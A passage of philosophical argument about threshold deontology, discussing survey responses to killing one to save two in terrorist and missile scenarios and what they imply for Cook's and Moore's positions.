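Cook's proposal to place the threshold of a constraint where people's considered judgements waver faces a related difficulty. People were evenly split about killing one person to save two in the terrorist story, but four in five approved in the missile story. If the threshold is different for means and side effects, the two stories may have different thresholds. But if the difference in approval comes from the amount of detail, as Ryazanov and colleagues suggested, the threshold would change with how vividly the story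 was told. Either way, many people were willing to break the constraint far below the level of catastrophe that most threshold deontologists have in mind. Moore could reply that they had not thought hard enough about what it means to kill someone, and the survey provides no evidence that they had.
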